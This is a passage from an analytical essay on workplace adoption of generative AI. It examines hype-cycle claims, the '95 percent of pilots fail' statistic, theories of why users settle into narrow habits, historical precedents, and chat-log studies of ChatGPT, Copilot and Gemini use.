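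Truong looked for the curve in social media instead, scoring the sentiment and emotion of a large set of tweets about generative AI over time, and presents the work as a validation of the hype cycle for the technology. Tweets are reasonable evidence of the mood of people who post about generative AI, but they don't show what those people do at work. The study, from April 2025, was also too early to test the end of the curve, since Gartner did not expect generative AI to reach the plateau before about 2027.

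### Above the 30 percent mark and in the trough

Linden and Fenn put adoption at less than 5 percent of a technology's audience in the trough and roughly 30 percent at the start of the plateau. Gartner placed generative AI in the trough in 2025, but about 37 percent of American workers were using it for work that August. If workers are the audience, generative AI had already passed the threshold for the plateau.

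Gartner could reply that its clients are organisations, so the relevant audience is companies that have deployed the technology. A company has not deployed it just because an employee pastes an email into a free chatbot. This is a fair point, and it would explain how adoption could be high among workers but low among enterprises.

However, the reply works better for some products than for others. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Project NANDA group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives separate figures for general-purpose chatbots and for task-specific tools, such as a contract analysis system built into a company's workflow. In its sample, 40 percent of organisations had successfully implemented general-purpose chatbots, but only 5 percent had successfully implemented task-specific tools. By the 2003 thresholds, the chatbots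 would be past the start of the plateau, even when adoption is counted by organisation, and the task-specific tools would be around the end of the trough, although Gartner used a single dot for generative AI to cover both.

### The headline that 95 percent of pilots fail

The same report was the source of the widely repeated claim that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots fail. A pilot is a small trial that a company runs before deciding whether to use a tool more broadly. Fortune (2025) reported that about 5 percent of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth, while the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss.

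Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They found that 60 percent of organisations had evaluated a task-specific tool, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had successfully implemented one.

The 95 percent therefore includes many organisations that never ran a pilot. Out of 100 organisations, 40 had not evaluated a task-specific tool, 40 had evaluated one but not piloted it, 15 had piloted one without success, and five had succeeded. By the report's figures, then, 15 of the 20 pilots, or 75 percent, failed. For general-purpose chatbots, 50 percent of organisations had run a pilot and 40 percent had succeeded, so the success rate for pilots was 80 percent.

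The report also uses the term "success" loosely. It counted a task-specific tool as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had caused a marked and sustained improvement in productivity, profit or both. Elsewhere, it describes the successful 5 percent as pilots "extracting millions in value" and the other 95 percent of organisations as getting "zero return". A tool that saved each employee an hour a week could meet the first definition but not the second. It could also fail to meet the first if nobody mentioned the improvement in an interview.

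The sample is small for such a precise number. If the 52 organisations were the base, 5 percent would be two or three of them. Challapally and colleagues call the figures "directionally accurate" because they come from individual interviews rather than official company reporting, and warn that sample sizes and definitions of success varied. The report also contradicts itself, giving the number of industries studied as eight on one page and nine on another, and the share of AI budgets going to sales and marketing as both 50 and 70 percent.

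Timing may have lowered the success rate further. Challapally and colleagues found that large companies took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full implementation. A large company that began a pilot in January 2025 would usually still have been working on it when the research ended in June, and would have been counted as not having succeeded.

Project NANDA also had an interest in the report's diagnosis. The report blames most failures on tools that do not remember feedback or adapt to a company's work, and it recommends systems that learn. NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents that can learn and work together (Virtualization Review, 2025). The diagnosis may still be right, but NANDA's interest is a reason to seek independent confirmation.

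The report's findings on personal use received less attention but bear more directly on how people work. Only 40 percent of companies said they had bought an official chatbot subscription, but workers from more than 90 percent of the companies reported regularly using personal AI tools for work. One of the report's charts labels the second figure as the share of employees, which would be a much stronger claim. A company where three people out of 500 used ChatGPT would count towards the 90 percent of companies but add almost nothing to a count of employees.

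The interviews also suggest that people can use a chatbot often and still keep it away from their most important work. Challapally and colleagues found that 90 percent of users preferred to give a high-stakes task to a junior colleague rather than to AI. One corporate lawyer, whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, kept using ChatGPT for drafting because she could steer it until she got what she wanted. She thought it excellent for brainstorming and first drafts, but would not rely on it for sensitive contracts because it forgot her clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected.

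## Why people stop exploring a tool: theories and earlier cases

The corporate lawyer in Project NANDA's interviews kept ChatGPT away from sensitive contracts because she had seen it make mistakes. Other people may settle into a routine without ever trying a tool on harder work. Researchers who study post-adoption use, or what people do with a tool after they start using it, explain these routines in different ways. Some think busy people form habits early and stop looking for new uses. Others think people keep adding tasks as long as the benefit is worth the effort, and that the effort shrinks with practice. If the habit theories are right, many workers will keep using generative AI narrowly even as it improves.

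### Too busy to learn

In 1987 John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson, who studied computer users at IBM, published an essay called *Paradox of the Active User*. They noticed that people found computers hard to learn, and that those who learned tended to stop improving at a mediocre level. Experienced users kept using the procedures they knew, even when the software offered much faster ones.

Carroll and Rosson blamed two biases. The production bias is that people want to get today's work done, so they don't stop to read a manual or practise, although a little learning would help them get more done later. The assimilation bias is that people understand a new tool by comparing it to one they already know. A typist who thinks of a word processor as a typewriter can start typing at once, but has no reason to look for functions that typewriters lack.

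The same thing could happen to Ruth, the charity's grants officer. Suppose that two hours spent learning to give a chatbot the charity's templates and past applications would save her ten minutes a day. She would make up the time in 12 working days and be nearly 35 hours ahead after a year. But every day she has something due by five o'clock, and she can't spare two hours. Putting it off is sensible on any given day, but if she does so for a year, she loses most of a working week. The assimilation bias would also affect which uses she settles on. A chatbot's text box looks like a search engine's, so she might type short questions into it and never think of uploading a spreadsheet.

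Carroll and Rosson doubted that better design could remove these biases, because both are useful. They let people start work immediately and make sense of something unfamiliar.

Tyre and Orlikowski (1994), in *Windows of Opportunity*, studied how three manufacturing and service organisations introduced new technology into their operations. Users explored and modified the technology for a relatively short time after it arrived. As they gained experience, their use became routine, they made fewer changes, and unsolved problems became part of how the organisation worked. Their article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, describes effort and attention as falling dramatically after the first few months.

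Users went back to adapting the technology when something unexpected happened or they discovered something new, so later changes also came in bursts. Tyre and Orlikowski contrast this with the familiar learning curve, in which people improve a little at a time. They point out that most of the research behind that curve was on whole firms or factories, and totals can hide bursts. If twelve people each make one big change to how they work, each in a different month, the office appears to improve steadily all year, even though each person changed nothing in the other eleven months.

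Three organisations are a small sample for a general theory. Unlike most workplace technology, generative AI also gets new versions every few months. Each release could prompt another burst of exploration, or people with settled routines might barely notice it.

### Experience measured against expectation

Neither of those theories deals much with disappointment, which is central to the hype cycle. Bhattacherjee (2001), in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance*, adapted a theory from consumer research to explain why people continue to use a system after accepting it. After using the system, they compare it with what they had expected. The better it measures up, the more satisfied they are and the more useful they think it will be in future. Satisfaction and perceived usefulness then determine whether they intend to continue.

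On this account, two people can react differently to the same output. For example, Ruth and her colleague Tom might each get a draft application from a chatbot with a good structure and two wrong figures. Ruth is disappointed because she expected a finished application, while Tom, who expected nonsense, is impressed and so more likely to use the chatbot again. Exaggerated promises could therefore reduce later use, even if they persuade more people to try a tool.

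The model can also explain why a disappointed person may keep using a tool. Vedadi and Warkentin (2016), in *Continuance Intention on Using Mobile Banking Applications*, point out that satisfaction is about people's past experience, while perceived usefulness is about the benefits they expect in future. Either can be enough to keep someone using a system.

The evidence for the model is fairly thin. Bhattacherjee tested it on customers of one online bank, and only 122 of the 1,000 people who received the questionnaire replied. The model explained 41 percent of the variation in their intention to continue using online banking. Vedadi and Warkentin repeated the test with 256 American business students who used mobile banking, and the model explained 67 percent. All five hypotheses held in both studies.

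Both surveys collected answers from people only once, so neither could track how expectations and satisfaction changed. People who like a system may also remember it as having met their expectations. Both surveys measured what people intended to do rather than what they later did.

Continuing to use a tool is also different from finding new uses for it. A bank customer who only ever goes online to check her balance each week would count as a complete success in this model. To explain narrow use, the comparison has to apply to each task separately, so that Ruth keeps using the chatbot for summaries, which met her expectations, and stops using it for budgets, which did not. This is a natural extension of the model, but the banking surveys did not test it.

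### Weighing the gain from each task against its cost

Bick and colleagues start from individual tasks. In their model, a worker uses generative AI for a task when the gain in productivity is greater than the cost of using it:

gain > task cost + worker cost + residual cost

The task cost is the same for everyone who does the task. It is high, for example, if people have to experiment a lot to get good results or if the work involves confidential data. The worker cost is the same across all of one person's tasks and reflects her skills, beliefs, preferences and past experience with AI. The residual cost is specific to one person doing one task. One worker might find AI easier to use for coding than for brainstorming, while another finds the opposite.

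The adoption rate for a task is then the share of workers doing it for whom the gain outweighs the combined drawbacks. This explains how two people with the same job can make different choices without either being wrong. Exposure scores, which estimate from a task's description how much AI could speed it up, can be poor predictors of actual use because they may estimate the gain correctly but miss the drawbacks.

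Using a tool takes less effort as a worker gains experience. Someone might first learn to use a chatbot for a task with an obvious benefit, such as shortening a long document. By then she has learned much of how to phrase requests and where the tool tends to go wrong, so using it for another task can be worthwhile even if the benefit is smaller.

In this model, task cost includes checking cost, the time and effort needed to find out whether the output is right. The invented figures below show how much difference checking cost can make, comparing Ruth's quick lookups, such as whether a fund accepts small organisations, with the full quarterly report to a funder. Every figure is in minutes for each hour the work would take by hand.

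| | Quick lookups | Full report | Full report, after six months' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain before checking | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Task cost (checking) | 12 | 35 | 35 |
| Worker cost | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Residual cost | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total cost | 30 | 53 | 43 |
| Worth using AI? | Yes | No | Yes |

A lookup takes Ruth ten minutes by hand, so she can do six in an hour. Checking the AI's answers to those six on the fund's website takes her two minutes each, or 12 minutes in total. The report takes her four hours by hand, and checking the AI's version takes two hours and twenty minutes, or 35 minutes for each hour of manual work. Before checking, the AI saves the same proportion of time on both tasks, but at first only the lookups are worth giving to it.

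The report is harder to check than a lookup because it contains dozens of claims from several files, whereas a lookup produces one fact that Ruth knows where to find. She also has to notice what the report leaves out, such as a project the AI missed. That requires knowing what is in the project files, and reading them is a large part of writing the report.

After six months, Ruth's worker cost has dropped from 15 minutes to 5, which is enough to make the AI worth using for the report. But if checking took 48 minutes instead of 35, experience alone would not be enough. Checking and the residual cost would total 51 minutes, so the AI would not be worth using even if her worker cost were zero. She would need a more reliable AI system or a quicker way to check its output.

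In the meantime, Ruth could use AI for part of the report. If she asks it to turn her own project notes into two paragraphs, she can check the result just by reading it, because she already knows the facts. This may be one reason people use chatbots so much for drafting and summarising. Someone who wrote the notes or attended the meeting can check the output much faster than someone who has to look everything up.

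### Opposite predictions about breadth

The habit theories predict that the range of tasks a worker uses a tool for will stop changing early. She tries a chatbot on several tasks in her first few weeks, settles on three, and still uses it for the same three a year later. In the cost-threshold model, her worker cost falls as she gains experience, so the three tasks might become five and then seven. Tyre and Orlikowski's account allows that she could stay at three for most of the year, then jump to six after a colleague shows her something new.

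If Ruth stopped trying new uses for the tool, that would not prove habit was the cause, because she would eventually run out of things to learn anyway. Once she knows the tool well, using it can't take much less effort, and the remaining tasks may be too much work to check. Her behavior would look the same as that of someone who had stopped exploring out of habit.

The difference should appear when the tool improves. If Ruth has been weighing the effort against the benefit, she will start using AI for the report soon after checking becomes easy enough, but if she has stopped looking, she will carry on as before until something interrupts her routine. Comparing new users with old ones could also help. Newcomers who explore the improved version might find more uses for it than more experienced users who formed their habits on an earlier one. It is hard to separate these effects with a survey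 taken at one time. Bick and colleagues found that people who had been using generative AI for at least six months used it for slightly more tasks, but this may be partly because keen people started earlier.

Both kinds of theory can also be true of the same person. The cost-threshold model assumes that Ruth knows roughly what she would gain from using AI for a task. But she can only find out by trying, and the production bias gives her a reason not to try, so a task could be past the threshold for months before she noticed.

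### Voice assistants

Voice assistants are probably the closest precedent for chatbots, because they also accept requests in ordinary language and leave users to work out what to ask for. Apple launched Siri in 2011, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon followed. In one survey from the mid-2010s, 98 percent of iPhone users had tried Siri, but only 30 percent used it regularly.

Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, interviewed 14 people, ten of whom used Siri, between November 2014 and February 2015. All considered themselves regular users and had used an assistant for at least a month. All but one had begun by playing with the assistant, for example by looking for jokes its makers had hidden in it.

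The uses that lasted were simple. The most common was asking about the weather, followed by setting reminders. People also set alarms, got directions, made lists, added calendar entries and played music. The main attraction was being able to do these things while cycling, driving or looking after children. One man said each appointment or alarm would otherwise take him four to seven steps on his phone, not counting the typing.

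People gave several reasons for not going further:

- The assistant had failed at a task too often. Most people made up their minds after between two and six failures. One participant, Allan, gave up on booking cinema tickets this way, and another, Sarah, concluded, "you're always going to be rubbish".
- A mistake would be embarrassing. The task that people most often refused to hand over was making a phone call, because the assistant might ring the wrong person.
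- They didn't know what else to ask for. Half of them said that they did not know what their assistant could do.
- Using the assistant interrupted what they were doing. Sarah tried it while driving and while her hands were full with the children, but kept having to stop and type.

The effort of checking partly explains this. Luger and Sellen found that people avoided complex tasks, particularly when they couldn't see confirmation on the screen. A spoken assistant is most useful when someone's eyes and hands are busy, which is also when its work is hardest to check.

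The interviews support more than one theory. People with less technical knowledge tended to start with higher expectations and became less willing to experiment after a failure. Those with more technical knowledge expected less and were more forgiving, as Bhattacherjee's model would suggest. But people who used their assistant at least daily got better at it, and each success encouraged them to look for other uses, as the learning theories predict.

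Two of the 14 described themselves as serious users and worked hard to find out what Siri could do. Graham told Siri who his parents were so that it could remind him to phone his mother when he reached his father's house. Andy, who gave advice on remote care, had bought an iPhone specifically to find uses for Siri with his clients. He had a professional reason to explore, which may matter for office workers too, since exploring is easier to justify when it is part of the job.

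The study had only 14 participants, so its findings are better evidence of why people settle than of how many do. Luger and Sellen also recruited people who were still using an assistant, so they would have missed most of those who had given up completely. The participants described from memory how their use had changed.

Studies of smart speakers used the devices' logs, so they didn't depend on what people remembered. In *Understanding the Long-Term Use of Smart Speaker Assistants* (2018), Frank Bentley and colleagues analysed 65,499 commands to Google Home speakers in 88 homes, over an average of 110 days. On some topics, people's commands became longer as they tried new ways of talking to the speaker, but people rarely explored new ones. They seem to have kept learning mostly within the uses they already had.

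In *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019), Tawfiq Ammari and colleagues examined 193,665 commands to 82 Amazon Alexa devices and interviewed 19 users. The most common uses were playing music, searching for information and controlling household devices such as lights. The study also included logs from 88 Google Home devices. These logs contain exactly as many commands as those in Bentley's study, so the two studies should not count as fully independent evidence.

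People used voice assistants for only a few things even though they could speak to them in ordinary language, so that kind of interface does not by itself lead to broad use. But habit may not have been the reason, because the assistants of the time were limited. Allan complained that when he asked about today's weather and then about tomorrow's, Siri offered to search the web for "what about tomorrow". If an assistant can do only a few things reliably, someone who weighs every task will end up with the same narrow routine as someone who never explores. Current chatbots handle follow-up questions easily and can do far more, so narrow use is less often due to the tool's limits. The fear of an embarrassing mistake is more likely to carry over to chatbots, since sending a funder a wrong figure is at least as awkward as calling the wrong person.

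### Electric motors in old factories

The electric motor is the best-known case against judging a technology by its early use. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why computers had not yet made the economy much more productive, and compared them with electricity a century earlier. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly another two decades to supply half.

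In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts down to each machine. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, and the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working. At first, many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with electric motors, which turned shafts that drove whole groups of machines. This saved some energy, but the building was the same and the machines stood in much the same places.

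The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. They could then do without the shafts, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Without heavy shafts to support, new factories could also be lighter and built on a single floor. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, and David estimated that the growth in electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the acceleration.

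Owners had good reason to wait, since their old factories still worked and it made little sense to scrap a sound building to rearrange the machines inside it. Many of the gains therefore came only with new factories, and with engineers and architects who knew how to design them.

Ruth's chatbot is a bit like an electric motor turning the old shafts. It writes paragraphs for a quarterly report whose format, deadlines and approval process were designed for a human writer. The equivalent of changing the factory's layout might be for the charity to record its results in a form the funder can check directly, which would make the report much shorter or unnecessary. Ruth could not make that change alone, however good she became at using the chatbot.

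The case of the electric motor can show only so much about habits, because owners and engineers redesigned the factories. The change did not depend on machine operators gradually finding new uses for motors. Carroll and Rosson could be right about individual workers even if the organisation around them changed. If workers settle into a few uses of AI, that does not limit what their employers will eventually do with it.

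The case also can't show that generative AI will follow the same path. David chose a technology that had already succeeded, so his comparison has the same survivorship bias as the belief that technologies usually climb out of Gartner's trough. Many technologies with modest early uses never gained larger ones. The timetable may also differ, because a company can change its software and procedures faster than it can build a factory. Rules about confidentiality and responsibility for mistakes could still take years to change, though.

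### Computers and the productivity J-curve

David set out to explain why the spread of computers had not shown up in productivity growth, which economists call the productivity paradox. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". U.S. computing capacity grew a hundredfold in the 1970s and 1980s, but growth in output per hour slowed from more than 3 percent a year in the 1960s to roughly 1 percent in the 1980s.

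One explanation is that statisticians failed to measure improvements in quality. Others are that companies managed their computers badly, or used them to take business from competitors without adding to total output. The explanation closest to David's is that the benefits took time to appear. Surveys of executives and statistical studies suggested that investments in computers could take two to five years to have any effect on the organisations that made them. American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, which many economists took as support for this explanation. Erik Brynjolfsson, who had named the paradox in 1993, and his colleagues also found that computers were associated with higher productivity, at least in companies that had reorganised to suit them.

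In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described more precisely how this delay affects measured productivity. Companies need to invest in things like training and new procedures before they benefit from a technology with many uses. National statistics mostly do not count these things as investment, even though they are valuable. Measured productivity therefore looks too low while companies are investing, and its growth looks too high when they later benefit. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

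For example, ten people in an office produce £500,000 of work a year. One year, two of them stop their normal work to redesign how the office operates, and output falls to £400,000. Measured productivity has dropped by 20 percent, although the office now has a valuable new way of working. Once all ten are back at their normal work and using the new method, they produce £600,000 a year. Measured productivity has quickly risen by half, but part of that rise is the return on the redesign work, which was not counted as output.

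Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that official figures for American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been about 16 percent higher if they had counted these hidden investments related to computer hardware and software. The correction is large, but it depends on estimating the value of investments that nobody recorded directly.

Not everyone accepts that computers eventually raised productivity across the economy. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2014) found little evidence that productivity grew faster after the late 1990s in the American manufacturing industries that used computers most. Where output per worker did rise faster, total output was falling and employment was falling even more quickly.

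For generative AI, the J-curve is a reason not to treat weak productivity figures as evidence of shallow use. A company that is handing whole tasks to agents might look less productive than one whose staff only use a chatbot to tidy up emails, because it is spending time on the change. But people can also use this argument to excuse almost any disappointing result, since a technology that never raises productivity looks much the same at first as one near the bottom of the J. One way to tell them apart is to look at what companies invest in. Later gains are at least plausible if a company is retraining staff and redesigning how it produces reports, but a company that has only bought subscriptions has made no hidden investment that could produce them.

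## What chat logs show people asking AI to do

Conversations with a chatbot are the most direct evidence of what people use it for. In a chat log study, researchers sort large numbers of real conversations into categories, usually with an automated classifier. Most of the logs belong to the companies that run the products, so nearly all the large studies come from those companies, which have a commercial interest in showing that people use their products for valuable work.

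### From a conversation to a category

Suppose Ruth pastes a paragraph about her charity's food bank into a chatbot and asks for a clearer version. Researchers count requests like hers by drawing a random sample of messages or conversations, removing names and other identifying details, and having a language model sort the text according to written instructions.

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) prints its classifier's instructions in full. Using the message and the earlier part of the conversation, the classifier labels a message 1 if it is probably part of someone's job (for example, "rewrite this HR complaint") and 0 if it isn't ("does ice reduce pimples?"). A second set of instructions divides messages into asking (seeking information or advice), doing (requesting an output such as an email or a piece of code) and expressing (everything else). Ruth's request counts as doing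 even though she wrote the original paragraph and will decide what to keep, so a high share of doing messages isn't evidence that AI is replacing people in those tasks.

For finer categories, many studies use O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the work done in each occupation. It lists nearly 19,000 occupation-specific tasks and 332 broader activities that many occupations share, such as editing written materials.

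Protecting privacy can mean losing some detail. For *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, a July 2026 study of the company's Gemini models, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) had a model summarise each conversation and then discarded the full text. They grouped similar summaries, summarised each group, dropped any group with fewer than ten users, and assigned the rest to occupations and tasks. Their classifier would receive a description of many similar requests, not Ruth's paragraph. If some people in the group wanted a light edit and others wanted a new paragraph, all of them would get the same label.

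Researchers check classifiers mainly by comparing them with people. For *Working with AI*, three human annotators labelled conversations without seeing the classifier's answers. Google's team also had a model write artificial conversations for known categories and measured how often the classifier identified the right category. These checks can show that a classifier labels conversations about as well as a person would, but not that either label reflects the user's actual reason for asking.

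The results also depend on whether researchers count messages or conversations. If Ruth asks one question about a deadline in one conversation and sends nine messages to polish a paragraph in another, 90 percent of her messages are about writing, but only half of her conversations are. Lookups tend to be short, so search probably looks less common when researchers count messages.

### ChatGPT at home and at work

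The best-known chat log study is a September 2025 working paper by economists at OpenAI and David Deming of Harvard, who also worked on Bick and colleagues' worker survey. It covers 1.5 million conversations on consumer plans, according to OpenAI's summary of the paper, *How people are using ChatGPT*. About 49 percent of messages were classed as asking, 40 percent as doing and 11 percent as expressing. Only about 30 percent of use was for work.

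Work messages differed considerably from the rest. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 56 percent of them fell into the "Doing" category. About 40 percent of work messages were about writing, and about 10 percent were about technical help, which includes programming. About two-thirds of all writing messages, at work or at home, asked ChatGPT to change text the user supplied, for example by editing, critiquing or translating it, and the other third asked for new text.

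In the study, the share of all ChatGPT messages seeking information rose from 14 to 24 percent in about a year, while writing fell from 36 to 24 percent. This seems to support the idea that people drift towards search, but personal use was also growing much faster than work use. Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that messages were evenly split between work and personal use in June 2024, and personal messages made up nearly three-quarters a year later.

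That change alone could raise the share of messages that seek information. Suppose people seek information in 10 percent of their work messages and 30 percent of their personal ones. If half of all messages are personal, the overall share is 20 percent. If personal messages grow to three-quarters of the total, it rises to 25 percent, even though nobody has changed how they use ChatGPT at work.

Writing is also the largest category of work conversations in four countries outside the rich world, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study with the same main title as the OpenAI paper. It made up between 28 and 42 percent of work conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

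People in organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise make similar but more technical requests. Chatterji and colleagues classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations into 60 kinds of task, looking at each organisation six months after it adopted the product. In a given week, more than half of active users used it for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. Large shares also used it to write messages, get an overview of a topic, or find facts and figures.

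Chatterji and colleagues measured both how many people used AI for each task and how many messages they sent about it. Many users asked for topic overviews, market research or answers to legal questions, but they sent relatively few messages about these tasks. If 60 people in an office of 100 each send ten messages about a document and the other 40 each send one message asking for an overview of a topic, 40 percent of the staff use AI for overviews, but overviews make up only about 6 percent of the messages. A study that reported only messages would make the office's use of AI look much narrower than it is.

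Industries also differed more in which tasks people tried than in which tasks took up most of their messages. Many more users in finance and insurance than elsewhere asked finance and tax questions, but most messages in that industry were still for writing and technical work. People seem to use AI heavily for the same core tasks and occasionally for others that suit their jobs.

### Search and editing in Microsoft's products

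*Working with AI* analyzed 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. Half were chosen at random, and the other half were conversations in which users had rated an answer. Users most often wanted to gather information, write or communicate with others. In 40 percent of conversations, the user's goal and the AI system's action had no activities in common, as when an electrician is trying to repair a circuit and the AI explains how.

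Bing is a search engine, so it is unsurprising that people used its chatbot to look things up. A product's design can also affect its logs in less obvious ways. *chATLAS* (2026) describes an assistant for physicists on the ATLAS experiment, which is unrelated to Google's study of the same name. About a third of the logged queries used a mode that only searched documents, but that mode was the default for much of the period. Its share fell sharply once the developers made the conversational mode the default instead.

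Chat logs from Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat are better evidence about work. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated that 82 to 89 percent of the product's use was for work. Their main sample was 175,274 prompts from free and paid users during one week in February 2026. They took one prompt from each conversation, so a long editing session counted no more than a quick question.

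Requests for information or to refine existing text made up almost 60 percent of prompts. Editing text was the largest specific use, at almost a quarter of all prompts, followed by general information questions at about 10 percent. Summarising, planning and meetings made up only about 7 percent combined.

Counts and colleagues also give results for groups of occupations. The table shows the percentage of each group's prompts in four of their categories.

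| Occupational group | Seeking information | Condensing text | Refining existing text | Producing new content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and architecture | 39 | 3 | 19 | 8 |
| Software development and IT | 37 | 3 | 17 | 7 |
| Legal and compliance | 35 | 5 | 32 | 10 |
| Healthcare and medical services | 31 | 7 | 28 | 13 |
| Human resources and administration | 28 | 4 | 31 | 12 |
| Marketing and advertising | 26 | 4 | 35 | 15 |

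Engineers most often use Copilot for search, but marketing staff more often ask it to improve something they already have. Every group shown asks for new content less often than for search or improvements. The table leaves out programming, which made up 20 percent of requests from software staff.

The mix of requests can change within months. In a separate sample of 5.3 million prompts from June to September 2025, information requests fell from 38 to 33 percent, while requests to refine text rose from under 22 percent to 28.5 percent. Counts and colleagues interpret this as users moving away from treating chat as a search engine.

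As they point out, these figures are only shares. If an office makes 38 lookups among 100 requests, and later makes 38 among 115, lookups fall from 38 to 33 percent without anyone searching less. The sample also covered just 114 days. In February 2026, information requests were still the largest category, and the top two categories combined had about the same share as in September.

### Whether use is mainly search and summary

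Chat logs only partly support the claim that people mostly use AI to search and summarise. Seeking information is the largest category in M365 Copilot Chat and one of the largest in Bing Copilot. In ChatGPT, writing is the most common use at work on both the consumer and the enterprise plans. The claim mainly leaves out editing, as many people write something themselves and then ask AI to improve it.

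Summarising looks surprisingly minor in the one study that measures it separately, but the true share is probably higher. Counts and colleagues included only the chat part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, so a request to summarise an email thread appears in their data if someone pastes the thread into the chat, but not if they press the summary button in Outlook. Other requests can also involve condensing text. If someone uploads forty pages of guidance and asks whether her charity is eligible, the chatbot has to do much the same work as it would for a summary.

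Editing a paragraph is still a modest use of AI, since it helps with one step of a task and the person who wrote the paragraph can check the result quickly. It fits the cost-threshold model at least as well as search and summary do.

### Decision-making in the Work Trend Index

Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) describes use of the same product very differently. It classes 49 percent of Copilot chat use as "cognitive work", which means analysing information, solving problems, evaluating and thinking creatively. Working with people accounts for 19 percent, producing work for 17 percent and finding information for 15 percent. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reported that decision-making was the largest single category, at 27.5 percent.

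The difference comes partly from what the researchers classified. In their main analysis, Counts and colleagues sorted prompts by what the user asked Copilot for, while the Work Trend Index used O\*NET activities to sort conversations by the kind of work they served. If Ruth asks which of two funds has the earlier deadline, her question could reasonably be classified as a request for information or as part of making a decision, since she may be choosing where to apply.

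Editing is harder to reconcile with the headline. The Work Trend Index used 105,000 conversations from North America in one week of February 2026. Counts and colleagues applied the same kind of classification to 105,000 conversations from around the world that month, and found that 22 percent of user goals were editing written materials. That is a larger share than the Work Trend Index gives to any one of "producing work", "working with people" or "finding information". If North Americans edit about as much as everyone else, most of the editing must be counted under "cognitive work".

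Microsoft may even be counting editing as decision-making, since the other kinds of cognitive work add up to only 21.5 percent. This is an inference from the totals, and North Americans might edit less than people who have to write in a second language. But if it is right, much of what Microsoft counts as decision-making is people asking Copilot to tidy up their writing. Explicit analysis also seems fairly rare in the prompt data, where analytical reasoning made up no more than 7 percent of requests in any occupational group.

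### How much of a task people give to Gemini

Most of these studies classify requests by subject, which is a poor measure of depth of use. Iscenko and colleagues tried to measure depth more directly. They sampled 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026, across the Gemini app, Google's AI search mode and the free version of the service that developers use to build on Gemini. About 14 percent of use in the app and the search mode was related to work.

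They had a model label the role that users wanted the AI system to play:

- Task automation: carrying out the main task, or a major part of it, from start to finish.
- Partial drafting and generation: producing a draft or component that still needs substantial work.
- Review and refinement: editing or checking something a person has made.
- Ideation and strategy: helping the user think through a problem.
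- Information retrieval and learning: answering factual questions or explaining how to do something.

People sought automation in fewer than 10 percent of conversations about cognitive work that can't be reduced to fixed rules, such as design or testing a hypothesis, and in more than a quarter of those about routine cognitive work. For manual tasks, such as testing a vehicle's components, they overwhelmingly wanted information. Anthropic classifies a much larger share of Claude use as automation, but its classification has only two categories.

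Iscenko and colleagues call this classification preliminary, partly because one group of conversations can contain several intentions. They also could not see what happened outside Gemini. A person may ask for a complete report and throw most of it away, or ask for five separate sections and paste them together unchanged.

They also report that in the median occupation with any observed use, people used Gemini for 21 percent of the occupation's tasks. A task counted if at least 25 users worldwide used Gemini for it. The figure combines everyone in the sample, so it doesn't measure the share of tasks for which a typical worker used Gemini. For example, if four of an occupation's 20 tasks reached the threshold, the result would be 20 percent, but it could come from 100 people who each used Gemini for just one task.

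The threshold can also hide tasks. Twenty users in a two-week sample are too few to count, although the same rate of use over a year would easily pass. In *Working with AI*, the estimated share of workers whose jobs overlap with AI use changes greatly with the minimum level of use that counts. Counts and colleagues estimate that activities missing from their Copilot data make up 37 percent of work in banking and 47 percent in consulting. These estimates have the same weakness, because an activity counted as missing if it made up less than 0.05 percent of the total. Their example for banking, negotiating contracts, is still plausible.

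### Features that people never try

Logs can also show which features of a paid product people have never tried. *The State of Enterprise AI*, OpenAI's December 2025 report on its business customers, found that 19 percent of people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least once a month had never used its data analysis feature. Fourteen percent had never used its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 12 percent had never used search. Among daily users, the figures were 3 percent or less.

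This could reflect the production bias, in which busy people stick to what they already know. Some may also have had no data to analyse. Most monthly users had tried each feature at least once, but a single attempt is weak evidence of a habit.

The same report links variety to time saved. People who used ChatGPT for about seven types of task reported saving five times as much time as people who used it for about four. If every type of task saved the same amount of time, the first group would have saved only 1.75 times as much. The two groups must have differed in some other way as well, so the second group might not save as much as the first by trying three more types of task.

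The difference may come from their jobs. Ruth mostly reads guidance and writes applications, while her colleague Tom runs events, translates leaflets, makes posters and keeps a spreadsheet of volunteers. ChatGPT can speed up more kinds of work for Tom, but Ruth wouldn't save time by using it for tasks her job doesn't require, such as making posters. Saving time could also lead people to use ChatGPT more widely, since someone who saves an hour on her first few tasks has a good reason to try others. Enthusiasts may also experiment more and give more generous estimates of the time they save.

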